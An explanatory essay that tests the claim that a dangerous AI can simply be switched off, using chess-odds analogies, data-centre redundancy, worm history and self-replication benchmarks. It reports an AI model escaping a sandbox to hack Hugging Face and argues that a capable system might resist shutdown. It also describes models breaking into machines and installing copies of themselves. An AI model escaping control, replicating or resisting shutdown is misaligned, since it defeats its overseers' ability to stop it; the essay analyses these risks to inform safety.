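# Why an AI that can be switched off could still be dangerous, and why people find this hard to see

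## The argument from the off switch

The off-switch argument is a common reply to the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of a society or of humanity that nobody can undo by stopping its cause. The argument is that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe because it is a program running on computers, and people can turn computers off. The fear is mainly about misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers or users did not intend. Some people who build AI share this fear. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that several researchers at Anthropic, a leading developer, warned that September that AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity.

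The idea of controlling a thinking machine by switching it off is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the BBC radio lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. That year he also supposed that machines might come to think better than people do. He expected the human species to feel "greatly humbled" even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

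The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes that remark in an October 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He comments that Turing did not put much faith in the idea. This goes a little further than the quoted words, because Turing neither promised that the power switch would work nor predicted that it would fail. Russell also reports that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to warnings about superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than people. He is well placed to judge, but this is his impression from articles and conferences, and he offers no survey to back it.

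In 2023, officials at the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" He answered with a list of properties that make a system hard to unplug. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) called the off switch "a common rebuke" to AI fears. She also noted that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had just said that people might soon need to think seriously about unplugging AI systems. Schmidt meant this as a warning, so people on both sides of the dispute cite the off switch, some as a reason not to worry and others as the plan for when worry proves justified.

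Within a year, President Trump has both called for an off switch and relied on having one. In April 2026, he told an American television interviewer that there "should be" government safeguards on AI, including a kill switch, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026). A kill switch is a technical or legal arrangement for stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency. In an interview broadcast by the British channel GB News on 3 September, a question came up about AI becoming a threat to people. Trump replied that people would always have something to stop the machines, as the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Trump Gave Away the Big "Little" Secret of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Axios quotes him as saying, "We'll have a little gear. Boom," followed by an imagined complaint about a robot he did not like.

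### What there is to switch off

The kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights by training. The program processes huge amounts of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. To answer a question, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. When nobody is running the calculation, the model is just a stored file and does nothing. In this respect, the intuition about the off switch is based on an accurate idea of what a model is.

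The file is easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model is harder, because it needs specialised chips with a lot of fast memory, and a company with millions of users needs thousands of them. These chips sit in data centres, buildings full of networked computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) typically runs in several data centres at once, with many copies answering different people. As Axios puts it, a company could turn off individual servers, but "there's no single plug to pull." Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. The developer of such an open-weight model may not know how many copies exist or where they are.

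A chatbot produces text on a screen. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. The difference lies mostly in the software around the model, which treats the model's output as an instruction, carries it out by running code or opening a website, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it. The model may run in a data centre in Virginia, but the agent's actions can have effects anywhere it can reach over the network. An agent with the password to a firm's accounts can act in those accounts, much as an employee can from home. If the agent starts a program on a rented server, that program may keep running after the agent has stopped.

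An AI can run in one place and do harm in another, as a case from July 2026 shows. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), an opinion article by the US congressman Ted Lieu, describes how OpenAI gave its most advanced model a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The system got out, reached the internet, took tens of thousands of actions and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. Axios describes several agents working together. OpenAI could stop a model running on its own machines, but that would not undo anything the agents had copied or altered on Hugging Face's machines, which Hugging Face would still have to find and repair.

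### What "switching it off" can mean

The phrase covers at least six different acts, and different people have the power to perform them.

| Act | Who can do it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| End one task | The user, or whoever operates the agent | The model, the service, and whatever the task has already changed |
| Close a service or an account | The company that runs the service | The same model in other services |
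| Withdraw a model | Its developer | The weights, and any copies in other hands |
| Delete the weights | Each holder, for that holder's own copies | Everyone else's copies |
| Cut a data centre's power | The operator of the site, or its electricity supplier | The stored weights, and copies running elsewhere |
| Stop every copy | All the holders acting together, or one company if it controls them all | The consequences of what the system has done |

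Commercial kill switches mostly work near the top of this table. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, makes one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no outside test of this. The product acts on the agent and its access, so the underlying model can keep serving other customers.

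Dahlgren's blog post *Just switch it off* defines switching off as deleting a model's weights so that nobody can deploy it, and observes that deleting files is easy enough. That is true of one file on one disk, but a developer is likely to keep backups. Deleting a stored file also does not halt a copy that has already loaded the weights into memory, so somebody has to stop that process as well. Cutting the power halts every process in the building, including any hospital record systems or bank websites running there, but it does not erase the disks, so an operator can start the model again once the power returns.

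Governments appear in the table only indirectly, because companies hold the machines. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the German broadcaster DW, the sponsors want the US Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a private company to shut down an AI model when control is lost. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, quotes him on the need for "clear authority and process", which suggests he thought the government lacked both. Even under such a law, the company would still have to shut the model down, and the order might not reach a foreign company or a private person with a downloaded copy.

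The nearest thing to a switch for every copy is a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. If the licence is withheld, whatever depends on the chip stops. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips carried the mechanism.

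### The four premises

People who appeal to the off switch seldom spell out the steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reach: one action stops all of it, meaning every running copy of the system and anything it has set going that could carry the harm further.
2. Warning: people learn in time that they need to take that action.
3. Use: those in charge take it.
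4. Non-interference: the machine does not prevent it.

Therefore an AI running on computers cannot cause a catastrophe.

Switching an AI off "in time" means noticing the danger, deciding to act and completing the shutdown before the harm becomes irreversible. A slow committee may be good enough if the harm builds over years, but if it takes an afternoon, all three steps have to happen within that afternoon.

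The argument is valid. If all four premises hold for every system at every moment, the conclusion follows, however capable or badly misaligned the system is. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside. But the premises have to hold for the most dangerous system anybody ever runs, not just for a typical one.

The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is removed. A company might notice a dangerous fault within the hour, shut down its servers at once and meet no resistance. But if it published the weights a year earlier, copies are now running on machines it doesn't know about, and it cannot reach them. Another company might hold the only copy and be ready to stop it at the first sign of trouble. But if the agent has spent months planting a flaw in software that power stations install, the company has no warning until the flaw takes effect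 and the power goes out. Turning the agent off then does not bring the power back.

People may not use an off switch even when they know a system could be unsafe. Dahlgren points out that a leading company that withdrew a potentially unsafe model would lose profit and market share and suffer bad publicity, and that most people would be reluctant to give up a favourite model over poor safety scores. The system could also interfere. An operator might try to switch it off in time, but it may already have persuaded the one colleague with the password that the alarm is false. Russell states as a certainty that a superintelligent machine would foresee being switched off and act to prevent it, since it could not achieve its objective afterwards. He deduced this about machines that did not exist when he wrote, so it needs testing.

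The off switch protects people only if all four premises hold, so it is less reliable than any one of them, even if each is fairly reliable. For illustration, if each premise had a nine in ten chance of holding in an emergency, and the four chances were independent, all four would hold about 66 times in 100. Nobody knows the real chances, and they are surely not independent, because a system that hid its activity would undermine both warning and non-interference.

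The intuition rests on the fact that every computer stops without electricity, but that fact supports much less of the argument than it appears to. It partly supports reach, because a person standing beside a server can stop whatever runs on it. But a switch on every machine does not amount to one switch for all of them. The fact has no bearing on warning or use, since both depend on what people know and want. It guarantees non-interference only after the power has gone, and a machine that interfered would do so beforehand.

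If a premise fails, the off switch no longer guarantees safety, but it does not follow that AI will cause a catastrophe. That would also require a system able to do harm on that scale, and some misaligned aim, misuse or error to cause it. A sceptic can deny that either is likely without mentioning switches. Many people probably mean something closer to a more modest version of the argument, that the off switch makes catastrophe very unlikely. One ingenious exception does not refute that version. People who fear AI and people who trust the switch both have to give reasons for their view of whether the premises would hold in the cases that matter.

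### Where the argument works

The argument is usually right in ordinary use. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets nonsense, all four premises hold. One click ends the conversation, the user can see the nonsense, the user loses nothing by closing the window, and the chatbot cannot keep it open. The premises hold nearly as well for a small firm whose agent starts deleting the wrong files, because somebody notices, stops the agent and restores the files from a backup. A developer whose new model gives bad answers can put the old one back. The evidence for this is everyday experience of software and knowledge of how it runs. It doesn't include a count of successful shutdowns, but it is good evidence for cases of this size.

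It gives weaker support to any broader claim, because the features that make these cases easy can change. The firm has one agent and can see what it does. In July 2026, OpenAI had many agents and presumably had every technical means of halting them on its own machines, yet they still got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since rebuilt its monitoring and, according to Axios, says the present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

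## What is meant by a failure of imagination

People who fear AI often call trust in the off switch a failure of imagination. This is a criticism of how someone reached a belief, so a person can fail in this way and still be right.

Suppose three people all say "we can always turn it off". Ruth has used computers for thirty years, has always been able to turn them off, and has never wondered how that might change. Martin has considered that a program might have copies on other people's machines, pose a danger that nobody notices, or talk its operator out of acting. He thinks each of these is unlikely within the next twenty years, and he can give his reasons. Joan has spent a minute trying to think of a way for a program to stop her from pulling out a plug. She can't think of one, so she concludes that none exists.

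Ruth and Joan have both failed in imagination. Ruth has overlooked some possibilities, and hearing about one may be enough to change her mind. Joan is harder to help because she assumes that what she can't imagine can't happen. Martin may be badly wrong, but his mistake would be misjudging some probabilities, and anyone who disagrees with him has to show which ones, not call him unimaginative. The same standard applies to people who fear AI. Someone who can't imagine how anyone could keep control of a very capable machine, and concludes that nobody could, is making Joan's mistake.

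Failing to think of a way is still some evidence that there isn't one. If a good locksmith works on a safe for a week and finds no way in, the owner has some reason to trust the safe. How much depends on how likely the locksmith was to find a way in if there was one. Joan's minute of thought was a poor search. A month's work by a security team would be a much better one, but the team's failure to find a way would be weaker evidence that a far more capable intruder would also fail.

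### Clarke and Dennett

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the phrase a narrower meaning. In *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), he looked at eminent people who had wrongly declared something impossible, and sorted their mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), a collection of extracts from the same book, includes the case of a Professor Bickerton, who in 1926 dismissed the idea of shooting at the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could think of, yields fewer than 1,500. Since the explosive couldn't lift even itself off the planet, he judged the proposal "basically impossible". The comparison was correct,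 but a rocket's fuel doesn't have to leave the Earth. It can burn close to the ground as long as it passes its energy to a small payload, and 33 years later a Soviet rocket sent half a ton to the Moon that way. Other people had worked out the principles long before Bickerton wrote.

A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster has organized the available facts correctly, but the decisive facts are still undiscovered and he does not allow that they might exist. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were using the spectroscope to determine it from starlight. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. Five years after he died, scientists in Chicago started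 the first nuclear chain reaction. Clarke thinks nobody could have imagined the spectroscope in Comte's time, and faults him instead for claiming that people would never find a way.

By these definitions, much of the trust in the off switch is a failure of nerve. Engineers have known for decades that files are easy to copy and that a program can act on distant machines. Somebody who knows both facts but still pictures a single plug is making the same kind of mistake as Bickerton, whose numbers were sound but who had the wrong picture of a rocket. "Nerve" may be too harsh a word, since many people have probably never put the two facts together. Saying that no future machine could ever get round its operators is a failure of imagination in Clarke's sense, because whether one could depends partly on methods nobody has discovered yet.

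Clarke's examples work better as illustrations than as evidence, because he collected declarations of impossibility that failed and did not count the ones that held. He himself treated perpetual motion as a wild dream. His list of things that people had long expected contains submarines and spaceships, but also telepathy, levitation and communication with the dead, so imagining something vividly can be just as misleading as failing to imagine it. He was also too bold about thinking machines, writing in a later magazine article that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001 and that nothing could be predicted once they did.

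Joan was, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's words, "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". He was writing about a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Almost everybody says that she learns something new when she first sees something red, and Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts.

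Dennett objected that people who answer this way haven't imagined the situation the story describes. Knowing every physical fact is so far beyond anyone's experience that they imagine Mary knowing a great deal instead. In his version, Mary's captors show her a blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she had already worked out exactly how each colour would affect her nervous system. Dennett claimed only that the usual version proves nothing, not that his own proved Jackson wrong.

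The same thing can easily happen with superintelligent machines. Someone asked to imagine a system far better than any person at planning, programming and persuasion may picture a clever colleague, or today's chatbot with fewer mistakes. They rightly conclude that the clever colleague couldn't stop them from pulling the plug, but this doesn't show that the far more capable system couldn't. Whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question, on which a sceptic may have good arguments.

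### The pictures people have in mind

People tend to understand a new machine as a version of an old one. Clarke writes that when the chief engineer of the British Post Office was asked whether the telephone had any use in England, he replied that the Americans needed it, but the English had plenty of messenger boys. His answer would have been reasonable if the telephone were only a faster messenger boy. Several ways of picturing AI mislead people similarly. Each is partly accurate, and only surveys could show how many people rely on it.

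Someone worried about the computer on their desk owns it, can reach the plug, and loses at most an unsaved document by pulling it. In a data centre, the staff can cut the power, the customers would suffer from the cut, and the person who has noticed the danger may be a researcher in another country with no authority over either. The 2023 blog post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* traces much of the scepticism about AI risk to the everyday experience that computers are not dangerous. That experience comes almost entirely from machines that do very little on their own. Russell came across a bolder version of this reasoning among AI researchers, who argued that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore cannot. That record, like everyday experience of turning computers off, is weak evidence about very different machines.

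People also picture AI as a tool that does only what somebody put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), a founder of the study of automatic control, wrote that the "man in the street" believed nothing could come out of a machine that had not gone into it. People often concluded that a machine must always remain open to human interference. But even if everything a machine does has its causes in the program and the data, the people who supplied them may not know what it will do, or be able to step in quickly enough to change it.

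Wiener's main example was a program that plays checkers (draughts). The programmer gives it a list of factors to measure, such as the pieces won and lost and how freely the remaining ones can move. From time to time the program stops playing and searches the record of past games for the weighting of these factors that best separates its wins from the other games. It then plays on with the new weights, and a trick that used to beat it may no longer work. After some hours of this, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them, although they remained clumsy in the endgame. The programmer had supplied every factor, but not the strategy. In today's AI models, nobody writes out the list of factors either, because training sets all the weights.

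A machine can also do harm by doing exactly what its makers asked. Wiener imagined a program that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the program may win by those rules and destroy the country. He also worried that people might not realize in time that they should turn such a machine off. That would be a problem even if the machine had no originality.

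A program with no body can still act through equipment that computers already control and through people who follow instructions on a screen. According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, people who are new to the debate dwell on the fact that computers have no arms or legs, which overlooks both of these routes. Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, used the plant's own equipment to sabotage machinery at the Iranian nuclear site at Natanz while feeding the technicians false information.

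One commenter on the post objected that this concedes the sceptics' case. If an AI can do harm only through robot factories, drones or laboratories, people can keep control of those and leave the AI alone. The objection is fair, and the approach may well be good policy. But it replaces the off switch as the main protection with a guard on every dangerous piece of equipment, and guards can fail, as they did when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at the heavily guarded Natanz site.

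The word "switch" also brings to mind a lamp. The person who sees the light is the person at the switch, nobody else minds if it goes off, the lamp does nothing to stay on, and the room goes dark at once. All four premises of the off-switch argument are true of the lamp, so anyone who pictures a switch on a wall assumes them without noticing. Stopping an AI service with millions of users is more like recalling a faulty car. Somebody has to spot the fault, the company has to accept the cost of the recall, and the owners have to respond. Some owners never do, and the recall doesn't help people who have already crashed. Recalls often work anyway, but they would work less often if the car could hide the fault.

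### Chimpanzees and Go

In a 2015 TED talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to people who say they would just shut a dangerous AI off. A reader's comment, *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, transcribes what he said. He first said that a system is hard to shut off once people depend on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet was. Then he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked the off switch to humanity, since they "certainly had reasons". He said that humans do have an off switch, and mimed choking. He answered that people are "an intelligent adversary" who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this than people are.

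The internet would be hard to stop even though it has no aims of its own, because it has no single set of controls and turning it off would hurt nearly everybody. This example shows how reach and use can make a technology hard to stop. It doesn't show whether a machine would interfere, because the internet does nothing to prevent a shutdown. It also doesn't show that a particular AI model must become equally widespread, since a developer can decide to keep a model on a few machines.

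The comparison with chimpanzees shows that an animal can be strong, have every reason to get rid of a rival, and still lose to one that plans better. According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, people have killed about 80 per cent of all chimpanzees in roughly a century without really trying, mostly through habitat destruction, poaching and disease. But chimpanzees never had a way to switch humans off. They did not build humans, test them in sealed rooms or decide what they could connect to. People can do all of these things with AI systems. The comparison describes a contest that one side has already won, while the off-switch argument is about the time when people are still in the stronger position.

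The same blog post makes a closer comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, where both sides were human. The Spaniards won by ordinary attacks and sieges, helped by steel, gunpowder and greater resistance to disease, and they suffered setbacks. When they first entered the Aztec capital in 1519, there were only a few hundred of them, and the Aztecs could probably have killed them. A side with an overwhelming advantage can therefore lose it before using it. However, the Spaniards also had thousands of local allies, and one successful conquest doesn't show how often small forces beat large ones.

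IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported the talk under a headline saying that superintelligence "will have no off switch". Bostrom was more cautious about the switch, concluding that people "should not be confident" of having the matter under control. He did predict that a superintelligent machine kept in a sealed environment would get out sooner or later, noting that human hackers find bugs all the time and trick employees into giving away their account details. That is a good reason to doubt any particular seal, but it doesn't show that every seal must fail. The reader who transcribed the passage added that even a perfect seal would protect people only from the machines inside it, since somebody else could build a dangerous AI and release it deliberately.

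Russell prefers a comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. He writes that people can no more "just switch off" a superintelligent machine than they can beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". Anyone can place a stone, but it is hard to know which squares are right because the opponent's replies keep changing the answer. Pressing an off button may be as easy as placing a stone, but it may still fail if the machine has already taken steps in case somebody presses it.

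The comparison also answers a common demand, that anyone who fears a machine should explain exactly how it would escape control. A spectator can often predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. The Elo system, which rates players of chess and other games from their results, makes this precise. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

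1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is about 0.99. The spectator can be nearly certain of that last result and have no idea how it will come about. To predict the winning moves reliably, the spectator would have to play about as well as the winner.

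People can still reasonably ask for the steps when they are asking about a particular system whose abilities they can measure. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* criticises the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for demanding a specific scenario, but a commenter replied that Aaronson had been asking specifically about the next versions of GPT. Someone who examines a given model and finds no plausible route to disaster is reasoning as Martin does.

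The Elo formula can't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, ratings are calculated from long records of games, and people and superintelligent machines have no record of contests over a switch, so nobody knows what rating difference to use for d. Second, skill at one task doesn't always extend to another. AlphaGo was far stronger than any human at Go, but a technician could have turned it off in the middle of a game, because it was trained only to play Go and not to protect its power supply. The comparison applies only to a machine that has the skills needed in a contest over the switch, including skill in computer security and in predicting human behaviour.

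### Starting with an extra queen

The formula also assumes that the players start level. An old way to make unequal chess games interesting is to remove some of the stronger player's pieces before the start. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine far stronger than any person, and special versions of it now play people online at such odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) estimates that, without one of its rooks, the engine would perform in rapid games like a human with an international rating between 2300 and 2500, roughly the range from a strong master to a grandmaster. The best humans are rated around 2800. By the Elo formula, such a player should score about 0.85 against an opponent performing at 2500. With level pieces, the same player would have almost no chance against the engine.

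Strong players who were short of time did badly even when the engine accepted a bigger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games that March in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. By the usual count, this left the human six points of material ahead, compared with five for a rook. The opponents included a grandmaster and several International Masters, the title just below. At first, each player had about three minutes for the whole game. After 300 games the engine had scored over 86 per cent, which is what the formula predicts for a player some 315 rating points stronger. The organiser then raised the time limit. The two sets of figures suggest that a large advantage is worth much less to somebody in a hurry, but they don't isolate the effect of time, because these were volunteers playing quick games online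 and the engine may have improved since 2024.

The engine overcomes its disadvantage mostly through its opponents' mistakes. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains its odd style using rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, but also doesn't exploit an opponent who picks rock too often. When far behind, Leela plays moves that a perfect opponent would punish but that people tend to answer wrongly. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, about a match with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, noted that the engine also avoids exchanging pieces, since exchanges simplify the position and help the side that is ahead. The same contributor pointed out that a player with an extra queen can lose a piece and keep a winning advantage, while a player with only an extra rook cannot.

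The off switch is an advantage of this kind, and nobody has measured how big it is. An operator who uses it early enough ends the game, which a chess player can't choose to do except by resigning, no matter how many extra pieces they have. But the operator can lose this advantage through a single mistake, such as giving an agent a password that lets it start copies elsewhere. The chess results suggest keeping things simple while ahead, which for an AI system would mean few copies, few permissions and plenty of time to check what it does.

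Some advantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A chess player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled they are. A model on one computer, with no network connection and an operator who only reads its answers, is in a similarly weak position, although it can still try to persuade the operator. An agent with passwords to thousands of machines has many more ways to use its skill.

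## Whether one action could stop every copy

Unplugging a desktop computer stops everything it is doing. A company that serves an AI model to millions of people can't let the service depend on one machine, because machines break. If a company has ten thousand servers and each fails once every three years, about nine fail every day.

Engineers therefore build the service so that no single failure can stop it. They load the same model onto many servers, and a program called a load balancer sends each user's request to a server with room for it. Other software checks every few seconds that each server is responding. If one isn't, the software redirects that server's requests and starts a replacement, usually before anybody notices. Batteries take over at once if the mains supply fails, and diesel generators take over from the batteries. The company repeats this arrangement at several sites.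 When the Indian Express (2026) explains why an AI kill switch would be hard to build, it begins with this spread of sites and backup systems.

Running a service at two sites greatly reduces its downtime. Suppose each site is out of action 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the sites fail independently, both are down together only 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Cutting the power to one site would mostly just slow the service down.

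None of this prevents the owner from shutting the service down. The company's staff control the software that restarts failed servers, and they can set it to stop every server and keep them all off. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers accidentally disconnected all the company's data centres from the internet with one command during routine maintenance. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The command cut off one of the most heavily duplicated services in the world, although the servers themselves kept running.

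If a model exists only on its developer's machines, a single shutdown command can usually stop every copy, though pulling a single plug cannot. The command works only while the control software does, so an intruder or an AI system able to alter that software could disable it.

### Copying a model and running one

The company's staff can't stop copies outside the company with a command, and making one takes less time than many people would guess. A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte per weight instead of two, is a file of about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second, which some homes have, can transfer the file in 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 22 hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so its owner won't find anything missing.

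Finding enough fast memory to run the copy is harder. The model may need any of its weights to produce each new fragment of text, so all of them have to be in that memory at once. The Nvidia H200, a widely used chip built for AI calculations, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough for the weights and leaves little for the text the model is working on. Eight of the newer B200 chips have about 1,440 gigabytes.

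Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, fits this estimate fairly well. It has about a trillion parameters, stored in a file of about a terabyte. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each fragment of text, which saves a lot of arithmetic but hardly any memory, because the next fragment may need different ones. Moonshot's instructions specified sixteen H200-class chips for running it on long texts, so a single server of eight is realistic with newer chips but optimistic with older ones.

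Thousands of people can therefore keep the file, but far fewer can run it at a useful speed. A suitable server costs several hundred thousand dollars and uses about as much electricity as ten American homes. Anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour, but the data centre's owner can turn it off.

People can get round the hardware limit by compressing the weights to half a byte each or keeping them in slower memory, but the model then runs more slowly or performs worse. In an extreme case, Zhou and Freeman, working at Anthropic, split a model across cheap Android television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). The model had 26 billion parameters, and the fifteen boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is a fragment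 of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes. Such a system could do some harm, but it would struggle to act faster than a person.

### Who holds the copies

Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* reports that he considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. The other two levels are decentralised, with AI programs that have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems. He thinks stopping everything at those levels would be much harder.

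An agent can be active on other people's machines while its model still runs on the developer's. Shutting off the model then still prevents the agent from taking further steps. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But whatever the agent has already started or changed on the other machines remains, as in the Hugging Face case.

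Stopping the AI is harder still if it has put working copies of itself on the other machines. Papernot gave the example of an AI spreading a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. People would then have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device", because any copy left running can spread again. Suppose a clean-up removes 990 of a thousand copies. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be a thousand again within a week.

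With an open-weight model, thousands of people may have copies before anything goes wrong. The publisher can take the file off its website, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded, or patch them when somebody finds a weakness. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, explains that users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests and disable any monitoring program that came with it.

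The same report put the best open models four to eight months behind the best private ones, based on outside data. If that gap holds, a capability that only a few companies have today will be available for download within a year. Governments or developers could decide not to publish the most dangerous models. That would preserve the ability to shut down every copy of them, but not of models already released.

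Still, downloaded copies of a model run separately, and most holders use theirs for their own purposes and would stop a copy that misbehaved. The difficult cases are holders who want the harm or don't know about it. Large open-weight models also run mostly on rented servers in data centres, so an order to the main hosting companies could stop many copies. It would not reach private servers, companies in countries that ignored the order, or smaller models on people's own computers.

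### What happened with computer worms

People have tried to stop every copy of a program before. Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. By the usual estimate, it infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. Programmers at several universities analyzed it overnight and circulated fixes, and administrators had cleared most machines within days. It helped that the internet was small and many of the people who ran it knew each other.

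Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had published the necessary fix a month earlier, but millions of owners had not installed it. More than ten years later, researchers were still finding Conficker on hundreds of thousands of machines. Many belonged to people who didn't know they were infected, or to organisations with old equipment that nobody wanted to modify.

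The Conficker worm is the best historical evidence against the idea that one action could stop every copy of a program, but it also shows that people can contain a program without stopping every copy. The worm was designed to get orders from a changing list of internet addresses. A group of companies and researchers worked out the list in advance and took control of most of the addresses, and the worm never did the damage many had feared. The same defence would work less well against an AI system that could plan its next step without orders.

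Size is the main weakness of the comparison. Conficker's file took up a few hundred kilobytes at most, so a trillion-parameter model is millions of times larger. Conficker could also run on any unpatched office computer, which could not run a large model. A worm could be small if it only sent requests to a model hosted elsewhere, but then whoever hosted the model could stop the worm's reasoning by closing an account.

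### Whether AI models can copy themselves

Researchers have been testing for several years whether AI models can spread without human help. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks introduced by Black, Stickland and colleagues, covers obtaining money, computing power and model weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. They found that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of its parts and were improving quickly.

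The UK AI Security Institute has tracked models' progress on 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

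A model that scores 60 per cent on the separate tasks may have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If it had to complete four stages in a row, with a 60 per cent chance at each and no retries, it would succeed about 13 times in 100. In a real attempt, retries could raise those odds, while a mistake might alert somebody and lower them. The UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate from start to finish.

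In May 2026, Palisade Research, a Californian group that studies AI risk, published a test of the whole sequence. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports the results. The researchers instructed AI models to break into computers with planted security flaws and start a working copy of a model there. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had to copy themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had to install Qwen because their own weights are private.

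| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

The 81 per cent therefore measures Claude's skill at breaking in and setting up a model, but Claude did not copy itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a specialist who points out that Anthropic's models had gone from 6 to 81 per cent within twelve months. In one run, the smaller Qwen model, which needs only a single high-end graphics processor, spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the test while the last copy was still working.

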